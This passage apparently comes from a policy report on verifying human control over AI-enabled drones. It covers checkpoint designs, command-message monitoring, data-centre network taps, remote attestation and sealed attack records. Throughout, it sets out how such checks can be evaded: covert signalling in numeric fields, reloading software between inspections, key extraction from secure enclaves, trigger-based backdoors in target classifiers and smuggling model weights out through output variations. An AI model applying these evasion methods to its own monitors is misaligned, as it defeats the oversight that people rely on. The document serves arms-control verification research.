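Because the owner could replace the software the day after an inspection, the inspectorate would need continuing proof that the checkpoint's code had not changed. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources could get around any of his measures. He uses the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A few altered drones would hardly matter by this standard, but a software update can alter a whole fleet overnight.

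Mittelsteadt also allows designers to separate the zones by software alone, which would be risky on a shared processor. An operating system can normally overwrite the memory of any program it runs, so a closed operating system could disable the checkpoint. A checkpoint with its own processor and memory, wired directly to the release mechanism, would be safer. It needs so little computing power that designers could choose a chip too weak to analyse video. Mittelsteadt's other proposal, a physical search for AI chips, would then be more useful for the open zone than for the whole drone.

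Inspectors would still have to confirm that no second wire leads to the release mechanism, and such a wire could start in any closed zone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider a similar inspection, in which a neutral party studies the hardware design to confirm that the AI cannot reach the firing function. The inspectors might also have to examine the devices themselves and repeat the check in some form for every device of that class. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to agree, because the inspection would probably reveal unrelated facts about the weapon, and an enemy could use almost any detail to design countermeasures. Mittelsteadt, by contrast, expects few reservations if engineers plan for inspection from the start. He may be right about a new bomb rack in a sealed metal box with one connector, which an inspector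 could examine without opening the rest of the aircraft, but older weapons would be much harder to inspect.

The design suits a drone that drops bombs better than one that crashes into its target, such as the Molniya, which has no release mechanism. A checkpoint could keep the Molniya's warhead inert until a signed order arrived, but the flight computer would still steer the drone. If the operator approves an attack on a truck 600 metres away and the software then turns towards a bus, the warhead is already live. The checkpoint could detect the change only by analysing the camera's images, and it would then no longer be a small component that an inspector can read. The same problem arises whenever an operator approves a target well before the weapon reaches it, as operators often must when they expect jamming.

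### What a monitor would read

A monitor at the checkpoint would read messages similar to those in STANAG 4586, a standard NATO wrote so its members could operate one another's drones. Edition 3 contains messages for cameras, radar, communications relays and "stores", which include weapons. SAI Global's catalogue entry, *STANAG 4586* (2017), lists a later edition as current.

The table shows a simplified sequence for the attack on target 14, the rocket launcher in the earlier example. The fields and values are illustrative and do not reproduce the standard's own messages.

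| Message | Fields that help to show compliance | Fields that expose tactics, position or network structure |
|---|---|---|
| Select, 14:02:07 | Message number 4101; operator's signature; target number 14; hash of the video frame on the screen | Console 7 controls drone 3; target's class and position |
| Authorise, 14:02:19 | Message number 4102; approves 4101; commander's signature; one weapon only; expires at 14:02:49 | Terminal 2 commands console 7; type of weapon |
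| Fire, 14:02:26 | Message number 4103; relies on 4102; operator's signature | Console 7 controls drone 3; weapon's place on the aircraft |
| Acknowledge, 14:02:27 | Message number 4104; replies to 4103; one weapon released; drone's signature | Drone's position and height; one weapon left |

The checkpoint would check the signatures and confirm that each message refers to the one before it. If these checks passed and the fire command arrived before 14:02:49, the checkpoint would release one weapon. It would also refuse any message number it had already seen. Otherwise an enemy, or a program on the drone, could record a genuine fire command and send it again. If the drone's computer tried to fire alone, it would have no signed messages to present, so the checkpoint would block and record the attempt.

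The times show an inspector that the commander approved the attack 12 seconds after the operator selected the target, and that the operator fired seven seconds later. The times from a few hundred attacks would also show an enemy how long its crews have to move a launcher once a drone has found it. The console and terminal numbers are just as sensitive, because they reveal which post commands which weapons and therefore which post to attack first.

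A monitor could remove much of this by reporting intervals instead of clock times, omitting positions, and replacing console numbers with random labels that change every day. The remaining data would still show whether an approval came before each shot. But the inspectorate could no longer check the consoles against a register of approved ones, or notice over several weeks that an implausible number of approvals came from one console. To verify a limit on the area of operations, the monitor would have to report positions, because the inspectorate would need them to check compliance.

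The inspectorate also has to decide where to put the monitor. Under STANAG 4586, a "vehicle specific module" translates the common messages into the format a particular aircraft uses. If the monitor is placed before this module, inspectors can read the messages in a published format but cannot check whether the module passes on the same orders. Placing it after the module lets them see what the aircraft receives, but in a format the manufacturer may want to keep secret.

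### A valid command without a decision

Mittelsteadt's inspector follows a trail that ends at a console. The console is a computer, and a valid signature does not show that a person there judged the target. Harack and colleagues note that a remote automated system could send the signal to fire. The whole attack would then be automatic, even though the AI on the inspected weapon cannot fire it.

Such cheating could be hard to see in the traffic. Software on the drone might use the last digit of its reported fuel level to signal that it had found a target. A program at the console could then reply, after a plausible delay, with a signed selection and a fire command. Harack and colleagues warn of a similar trick in data centres, where an owner could hide data in the last digits of numbers that look like noise.

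They add that a checkpoint would still limit such a weapon, because the weapon would have to stay in contact with the remote system, which is difficult under jamming. This limit would be weak if the console could be airborne, because an army could put the key in a larger drone a few hundred metres behind the attackers, where the link is short and harder to jam.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of human control in the US directive then in force. One is control by design, meaning the system must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The other is a "finger on the button", meaning a weapon must stop or ask for further input if it cannot finish the attack in the time its operators intended. Messages can provide evidence of the second kind of control, but evidence of control by design would have to come from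 tests of the weapon, the operator's screen and the training.

Physical keys of the kind that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would make approval harder to automate, especially if each key were a token that signs an order only while someone presses a button on it. Permissive action links are a precedent. Harack and colleagues note that these locks prevent unauthorised people from using many nuclear weapons. But such locks can only show that an order was authorised, not that anyone thought about it, and a small motor could press the token's button. A fingerprint reader would prevent a motor from giving approval, but a soldier could still approve orders without thinking by touching the reader whenever a light comes on.

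Two-step confirmation is more valuable if two people have to sign with separate tokens, because a cheating state would then need more accomplices or more altered tokens. The second person adds little judgement if both look at the same screen, with the same box around the target. A commander who first saw the video without the software's label could decide more independently, but this would take longer, and the messages would not show whether the commander had looked at the video. Designers could require proof of attention, such as typing a number that appears briefly in the picture, but current AI could probably pass any test that a soldier can complete in a few seconds.

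The rate of approvals is better evidence. If one token signs 240 attacks in an hour, its holder has only 15 seconds for each on average. A state could hide this by spreading the approvals over 60 tokens, each signing four an hour. But it would then have to employ 60 operators or invent them, and inspectors could ask about their shifts, training and pay.

### Network taps in AI data centres

Researchers working on possible treaties to limit AI development have proposed a more ambitious way to inspect machine traffic. Such a treaty might restrict what developers compute in data centres, where they train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a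 data centre that both sides trust. If the register is accurate and covers nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden project.

Inspectors need an independent record to check the register against. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, could provide one. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, network equipment keeps the full traffic for the owner and sends the inspectorate only hashes of it. The owner later supplies the original data to a neutral data centre, where computers check whether the data match the hashes and whether the work followed the rules, without showing the data to either side.

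*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers taps deeper inside the data centre, between servers or individual chips. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would probably have to store only random samples. Inspectors would re-run some of the sampled instructions on chips that both sides had secured. They would then have to show from the samples that the data centre had run the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

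Re-running is possible because a computer with the same program and data should produce the same result, apart from small numerical differences between types of hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on audits of commercial AI services, therefore combines two tests. The hashes must match exactly, to show that nobody has altered the records, but the recomputed numbers need only agree within a set tolerance.

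Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the data that enter or leave the building. Their design uses passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, so that each side can watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The owner can therefore confirm that the inspectorate receives only hashes. The device also overwrites spare fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, which leaves the owner fewer places to hide a message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers written into those fields, so neither can choose them.

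The inspectorate would need to test only a small part of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and it tests k records at random, its chance of finding at least one false one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 tests, the chance is about 96%, however much traffic there is. Nobody has yet built the device, and it would not stop all smuggling. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the owner of a very large data centre could still hide about 40 million bits per second in small variations in its models' outputs, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

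### Conditions missing on the battlefield

Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. They emphasise secrecy as the obstacle for weapons, but network taps also depend on practical conditions that a battlefield lacks.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that their device sits on the only route out of a data centre, which stays in one place and has cables that inspectors can find. A drone, by contrast, may have a command radio, a satellite navigation receiver, a link to other drones and a port for loading missions, and its crew can install another radio while working in a tent. Many drones also explode in the attack, destroying anything that a monitor has stored on board.

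A data centre has steady power, so cameras and sensors can monitor continuously for tampering. Soldiers may store a drone without its battery, in which case a monitor would need its own power supply to detect someone replacing the checkpoint. In flight, the extra equipment would add weight and use power, which matters little on a large aircraft but a lot on a two-kilogram drone.

Data-centre schemes also need inspectors who can visit the site, check the equipment and return when the owner changes it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. But an army near a front line could hardly keep inspectors safe or wait for them to approve each repair.

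Replay is the hardest condition to reproduce. Inspectors could rerun a drone's recognition software on a stored image and confirm that it draws the same box around the same launcher, but they cannot rerun the operator's decision. An operator who looks at the image again six months later may decide differently, and this would not prove that nobody made a decision the first time. Rerunning the software therefore cannot verify the operator's decision, which is the main concern of a treaty on human control.

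Sampling is less useful for the same reason, and also because the numbers are smaller. If a program approved five of an army's 500 attacks, an inspectorate that examined 50 at random would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and would have to examine about 300 for a 99% chance. Even then, it would have to recognise the program's approval from messages that look just like an operator's.

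Taps would be more practical at the other end of the link. Crews of large drones often work at permanent bases far from the aircraft, with mains power, fixed cables and room for inspectors. A tap on the outgoing cable could hash every command for later checks, and the inspectorate could count weapons as data-centre inspectors would count chip time. If a base has received 40 missiles and has 31 left, its log should contain nine complete sequences from selection to acknowledgement. If it contains only eight, the owner has to explain what happened to the ninth missile. This would not work for the small drones that both armies use in Ukraine, whose crews carry their consoles and move often.

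## Software attestation: proving which program is running

An inspector who has approved a weapon's program cannot tell by looking at the weapon whether it is still running that program a week later. Engineers check computers they cannot visit, such as utility meters and rented servers, through attestation, in which a device sends a signed report identifying the software it is running. An inspectorate could use attestation to check from a distance that a checkpoint, or a whole drone, still holds the approved code. But researchers developed most of these methods to detect malware, so they usually assumed that the device's owner wants the report to be true, whereas under a treaty the owner may be the one cheating.

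### One exchange in numbers

Attestation depends on a part of the device that its ordinary software cannot alter. In many personal computers and servers this is a Trusted Platform Module, a separate chip with its own memory and secret key. When the computer starts, a short program in permanent memory runs first. It computes a hash of the next program, passes the hash to the chip and only then starts that program, which does the same for the one after it. The chip combines each hash with the previous ones into a single running value. Software can add to this value but cannot reset it without restarting the computer, so a program cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

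In a toy version, the chip multiplies the running value by 3 and adds the new hash. If the hashes are 4 for the startup program, 7 for the operating system and 2 for the weapon program, the running value goes from 0 to 4, then 19, then 59. The inspector has already computed 59 from the approved programs.

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes the rest as an exchange of two messages. The inspector sends a fresh random number, called the challenge, and the device returns a result that depends on both the challenge and its own memory. Suppose the challenge is 21. The chip adds it to 59 and signs the total, 80, with the toy RSA key used earlier (private key 7, public key 3, remainders after division by 33). The remainder of 80 is 14, and 14 to the power 7 leaves a remainder of 20, which is the signature.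 The inspector raises 20 to the power 3, gets a remainder of 14 and accepts the report.

On Tuesday the owner loads a different weapon program, whose hash is 6, so the running value is now 63. The inspector sends a new challenge, 30. The owner can replay Monday's answer or let the chip sign a new one, but both fail.

| | Monday | Tuesday, old answer | Tuesday, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running value in the chip | 59 | 63 | 63 |
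| Challenge | 21 | 30 | 30 |
| Value and signature sent | 59, 20 | 59, 20 | 63, 3 |
| Remainder the inspector needs | 14 | 23 | 27 |
| Remainder the signature gives | 14 | 14 | 27 |
| Result | Accepted | Signature does not fit the challenge | Signature is valid, but 63 is not an approved value |

The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) explains that without a fresh number, an adversary could record a correct answer before altering the device and submit it afterwards. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists replayed answers among the attacks that a drone's attestation must withstand. Real chips hash the running value and the challenge together instead of adding them, and the inspector picks from so many possible challenges that none is likely to come up twice.

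Very small devices often replace the signature with a message authentication code, a hash computed with a secret key that the device and the inspector share. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) gives a time of 48 milliseconds for computing the code on an 8-megahertz chip, and estimates that a signature would take 57 seconds on the same chip. But an inspectorate that holds the key can produce answers itself, so in a treaty dispute an accused state could say that the inspectorate had invented the evidence. Signatures avoid this problem and are practical on slightly better hardware. *SEDA* puts the time for a signature on a 24-megahertz chip at about a third of a second.

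### Checking by stopwatch

Older drones may have no trusted chip. *ESAU* (2026), a paper on networks of small devices, summarises SWATT, an early method that relies mostly on timing instead. The inspector asks the device to compute a checksum over its own memory, reading it in an unpredictable order, and measures how long the answer takes. A cheating program can keep a copy of the approved code and redirect any read of an altered part to that copy, but checking each address first takes extra time. If the unaltered device needs 2.0 seconds and the altered one 2.2, the inspector can detect the change from the delay.

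The method requires conditions that are hard to meet. According to Asokan and colleagues, the inspector must know the messages' exact travel time and be sure nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program, and the adversary must stay passive during the exchange. Over a satellite link whose delay varies by 0.3 seconds, the inspector in the example could not distinguish the two drones. Connecting to each drone by cable in the hangar would solve this, but would be slow for a large force. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025), which proposes sending a drone to land on ground sensors and check them over a wired connection, notes that one check may take a few minutes. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 drones one after another would take 83 hours.

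An owner who wants to cheat can also fit a faster processor, or wire in a second computer that holds the approved code and computes the checksum in time. Timing the checksum is therefore of little use to an inspector who suspects the army of cheating, though it is useful to an army that suspects an enemy of infecting its drones.

### Attesting a whole swarm

Asokan and colleagues designed SEDA so that an inspector can check thousands of drones without questioning each one. The inspector sends a challenge to one device, which contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs, until the requests have spread through the whole swarm in a tree. Each device checks the software of the devices directly below it in the tree, adds up the numbers they report and sends the sum upwards. A session number prevents any device from being counted twice. If one drone in a group of eight is running altered software,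 the inspector learns that seven passed.

The researchers simulated swarms of up to a million devices. In a tree-shaped network, checking the largest swarm took less than 25 seconds on the 8-megahertz chip and less than 1.6 seconds on the faster one. In a chain, where every device has to wait for the next, the time grows in proportion to the number of devices.

They also suggest checking only a random sample of devices in very large swarms. With more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9% would estimate the share of altered devices to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. That precision is good enough for a factory, but the sample could miss a small violation. If a state had altered five drones out of 100,000, the sample would have only a 38% chance of including any of them.

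SEDA's basic version does not show the inspector which device failed, although an extension can list the failures. SEDA counts a device that does not respond as compromised. This is sensible in a factory, but in a war, jamming and losses would produce so many failures that the inspector could not pick out a few cheating drones. The network must also stay connected and keep the same layout during the check. *PADS* (2018) describes a protocol for swarms whose links keep changing, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes it as suitable for drones. The same survey describes a collective protocol designed for changing drone swarms, which confirms that every drone's configuration is up to date. But drone attestation is still at an early stage, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists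 lightweight attestation for fleets of small drones as a task for future research.

SEDA also depends on trusting the swarm's operator, which an inspectorate could not do under a treaty. The operator gives every device its keys and a certificate for its approved software, and the devices accept any software the operator has certified. In a treaty the operator is the inspected state, which could certify an altered program and have every drone in the swarm report it as approved. To prevent this, the inspectorate would need to sign the software certificates along with the operator.

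### Attesting what the program did

A matching hash shows that the approved program is in the device's memory. As De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, it does not show that the program ever ran, or that its output is genuine. It may also not reveal a change in the data the program uses. If a drone keeps its "approval required" setting outside the memory the chip measures, the owner can switch the setting to "no" without changing the hash.

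*C-FLAT* (2016) records the path that a program takes through its code. Programs contain many branches, points where the data determine which code the processor runs next. At every branch, C-FLAT diverts the program to a protected part of the processor, which adds the branch's start and end points to a running hash. It counts loop repetitions separately. A drone that waited for approval would therefore report a different path from one that skipped the wait, even though both hold identical code.

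The researchers tested C-FLAT on the control software of a syringe pump, which doses medicine. One of their attacks changed only a stored quantity, so the code was untouched and every step the program took was legitimate. The pump's report still exposed the attack because it included the number of loop repetitions, which showed how much liquid the pump had dispensed. Recording the path added 1.2 seconds to a dose of half a millilitre, which takes an hour at a typical slow flow rate. For the more demanding controller of a soldering iron, C-FLAT added 237 microseconds to each control cycle. A drone's flight software works much faster than either. If it adjusts the motors 400 times a second, each cycle lasts 2,500 microseconds, and the same delay would take up almost a tenth of it.

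Complexity is a greater problem than speed. The inspector has to know which path hashes are legitimate, and 30 independent two-way branches already allow about a billion paths. *C-FLAT* suggests reporting large programs in segments. Recording paths would also reveal little about target recognition, since a typical neural network performs the same multiplications in the same order whether it labels an object a tank or a bus.

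De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues chose a narrower goal for their design, VAPE, which later papers call APEX. It proves that a specific piece of code ran from beginning to end and produced a particular output. The hardware keeps a one-bit flag that no software can write. The flag becomes 1 when the code starts at its first instruction, and returns to 0 if anything interrupts the code, or changes the code, its output or the challenge before the report is complete. The device computes the report from the code, the output, the challenge and the flag. An inspector who receives a valid report with the flag at 1 knows that the output came from that code.

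The design added only 2% to the registers and 12% to the logic of a chip that could already attest its memory. Producing a proof took about 900 milliseconds at 8 megahertz in the worst case, when the code and its output filled all eight kilobytes of program memory. The best hardware for recording whole paths would have roughly doubled the logic of the same chip and needed more memory than the chip can address.

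An inspectorate could use such a proof to confirm that a checkpoint's program verified an operator's signature before it released a weapon. The proof would suit a flight computer less well, because the code must run without interruption and a flight computer must constantly respond to its sensors.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) tests a different kind of check on drone software, an "attestor" that examines incoming commands and detects malicious ones. The attestor does not prove which program the drone is running, but the tests show how much delay and memory use an additional check in the command path would add. In emulation with two widely used autopilots, the attestor added about a quarter of a millisecond and 14 megabytes. For one of the autopilots, PX4, the secure operating-system kernel beneath the attestor added more delay, raising it from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds on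 its own. The operator could still control the drone reliably.

### What a match leaves open

Attestation compares software with an approved version, so it is only as reliable as the approval. If a state submits a program with a hidden path to the weapon release, and the inspectors miss it, every drone in the fleet will correctly attest that it is running the approved program.

Neural networks are particularly hard to approve because inspectors have no readable program to study, only the weights, which are numbers set during training. A hash would reveal a change in any weight, but not what the weights make the network do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with inspections of Soviet missiles, in which neutron measurements distinguished a banned type from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.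 They find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do, but Fujimoto and Benz say the field's methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Testing helps with ordinary behaviour but is weak against deliberate deception. A state could train a network to classify vehicles correctly unless a particular symbol is in view, in which case it accepts any vehicle as a target. If the symbol appears in one of every ten million images, an inspector who tests 100,000 images has a 1% chance of seeing it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty to malware that stays dormant until it reaches its real target.

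How much this gap matters depends on the rule. If a treaty requires a human decision for each attack, and a sound checkpoint blocks any command without one, inspectors don't need to examine the weights. But if the treaty restricts the kinds of target, as the Red Cross proposes, compliance depends on the weights. Leaving "person" off the list of permitted classes would not be enough, since a network can learn to recognise people under another label. Frequent retraining adds to the problem, because an army that updates its network every week to cope with new camouflage will give inspectors a new hash every week that does not show what has changed.

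Attestation also covers only the processor that the chip is attached to. An owner could connect a second computer, such as one of the Nvidia modules that investigators found in Russian drones, to the same camera and motors. The attested processor would keep running approved software while the second computer flew the drone. A noncompliant drone could also forward the challenge by radio to a compliant drone in a hangar, which would sign a valid answer. Registering a key for each drone would not prevent this if the owner moved the chip to the compliant drone. Inspectors would have to open the drone, trace the wiring and fix the chip in place so that removing it left visible damage.

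### Reloading after the inspection

A matching answer shows only that the approved program was in memory when the device was challenged. Specialists call this problem "time of check to time of use". *CASU* (2022) describes three steps in which malicious software enters the device, stays active for a while, then erases itself and restores the approved program. If all this happens between two challenges, neither answer will reveal it. A cheating state would follow the same sequence openly in its own workshops, loading autonomous software before a mission and the approved version before the next inspection. Fresh random numbers do not help, because the approved program is in memory when the challenge arrives.

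One solution is a design called RATA, which *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) presents. A small hardware component records the time whenever the program memory is modified, and no software can alter the record. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the inspector compares the recorded time with the date of the last authorised update. If that update was on 3 March and the device reports a change at 2:14 a.m. on 11 June, someone has tampered with it, even if the approved program is back in place. A second version works without a clock by linking each change to the inspector's challenges. RATA also makes most checks faster, because the device usually has to process only the 32-byte record instead of its whole memory.

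RATA's record of changes is probably the most useful idea in the attestation literature for a treaty, since a state could no longer hide a change by undoing it. But RATA is meant for simple processors that run programs directly from permanent memory. A computer capable of recognising vehicles copies its programs into working memory, whose contents change constantly, and an attacker may alter the code there after the chip has measured it. *Remote Attestation* describes this weakness for the attestation program itself. The record of changes would therefore suit a checkpoint better than the computer that analyses the video.

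#### Locked updates

A stricter option is to prevent unauthorised software changes. *CASU* combines attestation with secure updates, so that the device accepts new software only through a protected procedure. In a civilian product, the manufacturer authorises the update, but a treaty could require signatures from both the state and the inspectorate.

States would dislike this, because an army that has to adapt its drones to new forms of jamming could not wait for approval of a software fix any more than it could wait for approval of a repair. The inspectorate would also learn how often a state updates its weapons, and a hostile employee there could delay an urgent fix. States might accept a double lock on a checkpoint, whose program should rarely need to change, if they could update everything else freely. Another option would be to allow an emergency override, if each use left a record that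 the state had to explain later.

#### Repeated challenges

Frequent challenges leave less time for cheating. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* defines "age of trust" as the time since a device was last verified, and proposes scheduling visits to keep it low. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the weapon with a device that occasionally hashes the weapon's code and broadcasts the result to an observer. However, broadcasting during a mission reveals a drone's position, and a drone flying in radio silence cannot answer challenges.

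Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, propose that devices measure themselves and store the results until the inspector collects them, which removes the need for a radio link in flight. The timing must be unpredictable, or the owner will restore the approved program just before each measurement. If a drone measures itself at a random moment once an hour and runs forbidden software for 20 minutes of that hour, the measurement has a one in three chance of catching it. Over ten such flights, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 98%. An attack drone that explodes on its first flight offers only one chance of detection, and the explosion destroys the stored results.

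#### Scrambled code

Anti-tamper techniques make software hard to alter or copy. One technique, obfuscation, rewrites a program so that it does the same work but people cannot understand it. Mittelsteadt suggested in 2021 that inspectors could keep an obfuscated copy of a weapon's code without learning how it works, and compare it with the weapon's code at the next visit. He acknowledged that the method was immature, and cited an estimate by the US defence research agency DARPA that experts needed only about a day to undo the best available techniques. AI agents that can rebuild the source code of video games have probably made obfuscation less secure since then.

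Obfuscation seems to add little to a hash. A hash also reveals any change, without giving the inspectorate a working copy of the weapon's software that an enemy could search for flaws. Mittelsteadt's reason for using obfuscation is that two different programs might share a hash, but he considers this immensely improbable. Obfuscation also hides the program's purpose from the inspector, so it would be a good way to conceal a forbidden mode in code submitted for approval.

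#### Radio emissions from the processor

Processors give off faint radio waves in patterns that depend on the instructions they execute. In Mittelsteadt's proposal, inspectors approve the software and then attach a sensor to the weapon, which learns the normal patterns and raises an alarm if it detects an unfamiliar one. The sensor never reads the code or relies on the processor to report on itself. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a nearly identical method detected injected malware more than 99% of the time.

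That result may not carry over to a treaty. Malware adds new activity, whereas switching off "approval required" only removes one short wait from the program. Two neural networks with the same design but different weights perform the same operations, so their emissions would be very similar. Mittelsteadt lists other difficulties, including ageing circuits and interference from power lines and jammers, which are common around drones in war. Even if each sensor raised a false alarm only once every 100 days, a force of 2,000 drones would produce 20 a day, each requiring a visit.

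Mittelsteadt considers it an advantage that the emissions are garbled, because a sensor picks up too little to reconstruct an algorithm. But he says that intercepted emissions can reveal a system's functions and even its code, so the state that owns the system may also object to the recordings out of concern about who has access to them.

### When the inspected state holds the chip

All these methods except timing and emission monitoring depend on nobody being able to extract the secrets stored in the trusted hardware. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access can extract them from some of the most widely used hardware. The attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, targeted secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside server processors. Cloud companies use enclaves to assure customers that nobody can read their data, and an enclave can also sign an attestation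 of the code it ran.

The two earlier attacks worked only on older types of memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers, and describes the attack as cheap, simple and complete within three minutes. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, which are hard to get in a cloud company's guarded building, but an army has both from the day it buys the computer.

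The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its product is not meant to resist such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fix. This is a reasonable commercial decision, because most customers fear hackers and dishonest cloud employees more than a laboratory with unlimited time. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. SEDA's main security analysis assumes no physical tampering, although Asokan and colleagues discuss ways to limit it.

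A treaty has to assume the opposite. The inspected state owns the weapon, can keep it in a closed building for years and can practise extracting keys from as many spare chips as it likes. If it extracts a chip's private key, it can produce valid signatures without the chip. In the toy example, anyone who knows that the private key is 7 can sign the value 59 for every new challenge, so the inspector's checks would all pass whatever program the drone is running.

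The 2025 attacks targeted server processors that exchange large amounts of data with separate memory, so they do not prove that every attestation chip would fail in the same way. A small chip that keeps its key and its few kilobytes of memory inside one package is harder to attack, but a state's weapons laboratories have far more money than the university researchers behind TEE.fail. If each chip had its own key, a state would have to break thousands of chips to cheat with a whole fleet. Inspectors could also collect some chips at random and check them for tampering.

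### Who would make and certify the chip

The inspectorate can rely on a valid signature only if it knows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The manufacturer normally vouches for this with a certificate, a signed statement that links the chip's public key to the product. But whoever issues the certificates can also issue one for a key stored in an ordinary computer, and the inspectorate would accept that computer's reports.

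The inspected state's own industry is an unsatisfactory supplier of the chips because it could keep copies of the private keys or produce a few extra certificates. If a rival supplied them, the inspected state would fear a hidden function that disabled its weapons or gave away their positions, and the rival could stop deliveries in a crisis.

Harack and colleagues propose purpose-built verification hardware for data centres, and a similar approach might work for weapons because the chip can be very simple. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a desktop computer to check hardware modules for both attestation and proof of execution. The modules total 1,385 lines of code, and the check took about three minutes. Both sides could study a design of that size in full. The chip does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so an older factory in a neutral country could make it. The remaining difficulty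 is showing that the finished chip matches the design, which requires the methods for building devices that both sides trust.

The chips could generate their own private keys after delivery, so that no factory had a copy. The state and the inspectorate could then both sign each certificate, in the same room, and record which weapon the chip was going into. A force that loses thousands of drones a month would need a large stock of certified spare chips near the front. Every spare could sign reports for a weapon that did not contain it, so the inspectorate would have to keep count of the chips as well as the drones.

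## Sealed records of each attack, checked afterwards

Attestation can show which program a weapon is running, but a treaty on human control is mainly about attacks. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that inspectors check individual attacks afterwards, using sealed engagement records. A weapon might still contain an autonomous mode that the inspectors never find, but the state would have to show that a person ordered any attack they asked about.

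### Why they gave up on advance proof

To prove that a weapon cannot attack on its own, an inspector has to rule out every hidden path in its software that would let it do so. Gubrud notes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure or encrypt it. Altmann also mentions the problem of software being reloaded after an inspection. A US commission on AI concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable".

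Gubrud proposed verifying human control instead of the absence of autonomy. An inspector would look for evidence that an accountable person selected a target and ordered the attack. This is much easier than showing that a large program has no capacity for autonomy.

The disadvantage is that the inspectorate learns of a violation only after the attack, and learns nothing about autonomous modes that a state saves for a major war. Gubrud relies on national intelligence and inspections of factories and bases to reveal preparations on that scale. Altmann considered live monitoring of attacks but rejected it because it could interfere with military operations and let enemies obtain combat information.

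### From the console to the inspectorate

The earlier attack on target 14 illustrates the scheme. A recorder at the console stores the commands, the video and other data that the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, and the identity codes of the operator and the commander. This record ends with the fire command in the 2013 version and shortly afterwards in Altmann's 2024 version. A second recorder, on the drone, logs the missile's release, the time and other data from the weapon. The state keeps both recordings.

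Each recorder is connected to a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are public. The glass box stores a hash of the record together with the time, and Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". The console also sends its identifier over the command link to the drone's glass box. The table uses invented four-character hashes; real ones would be much longer.

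| Time | Event | Console's glass box stores | Drone's glass box stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:26 | Operator sends the fire command | 14:02:26 | |
| 14:02:27 | Drone releases one missile | | 14:02:27 |
| 14:02:31 | Console completes its record | Hash 7F3A | |
| 14:02:32 | Console sends its identifier to the drone | | 7F3A, 14:02:26 |
| 14:02:33 | Drone completes its record | | Hash C20B |

The console's recorded time must be earlier than the drone's, because a command sent at 14:02:26 cannot have caused a release at 14:02:25. Finding 7F3A in the drone's box shows that this drone was in contact with this console around the time of the attack. Gubrud and Altmann want the drone's box to detect the firing independently, receive a signal from the weapon, or do both. Independent detection is safer because a cheating state could switch off the signal.

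Inspectors visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the boxes work and are properly installed. In Altmann's version, consoles can also copy their identifiers to a national server, from which the inspectorate downloads them over a secure channel. Frequent collection matters because, until the hashes leave the country, a state that has broken into a glass box can replace a record and its hash together.

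The inspectorate needs very little storage. A million hashes of 32 bytes take up 32 megabytes, about as much as 51 seconds of the drone's video. If the state keeps one minute of each of the two videos, it stores about 75 megabytes per attack, or 75 terabytes for a million attacks, which fits on a few large hard drives. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. This is plausible for large drones but less so for cheap ones that an army loses by the thousand, because each would need its own box.

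Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the inspectorate's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would be readable. A thief who also knew which console had produced each identifier could work out how many attacks each console had ordered and when.

### When a state must open a record

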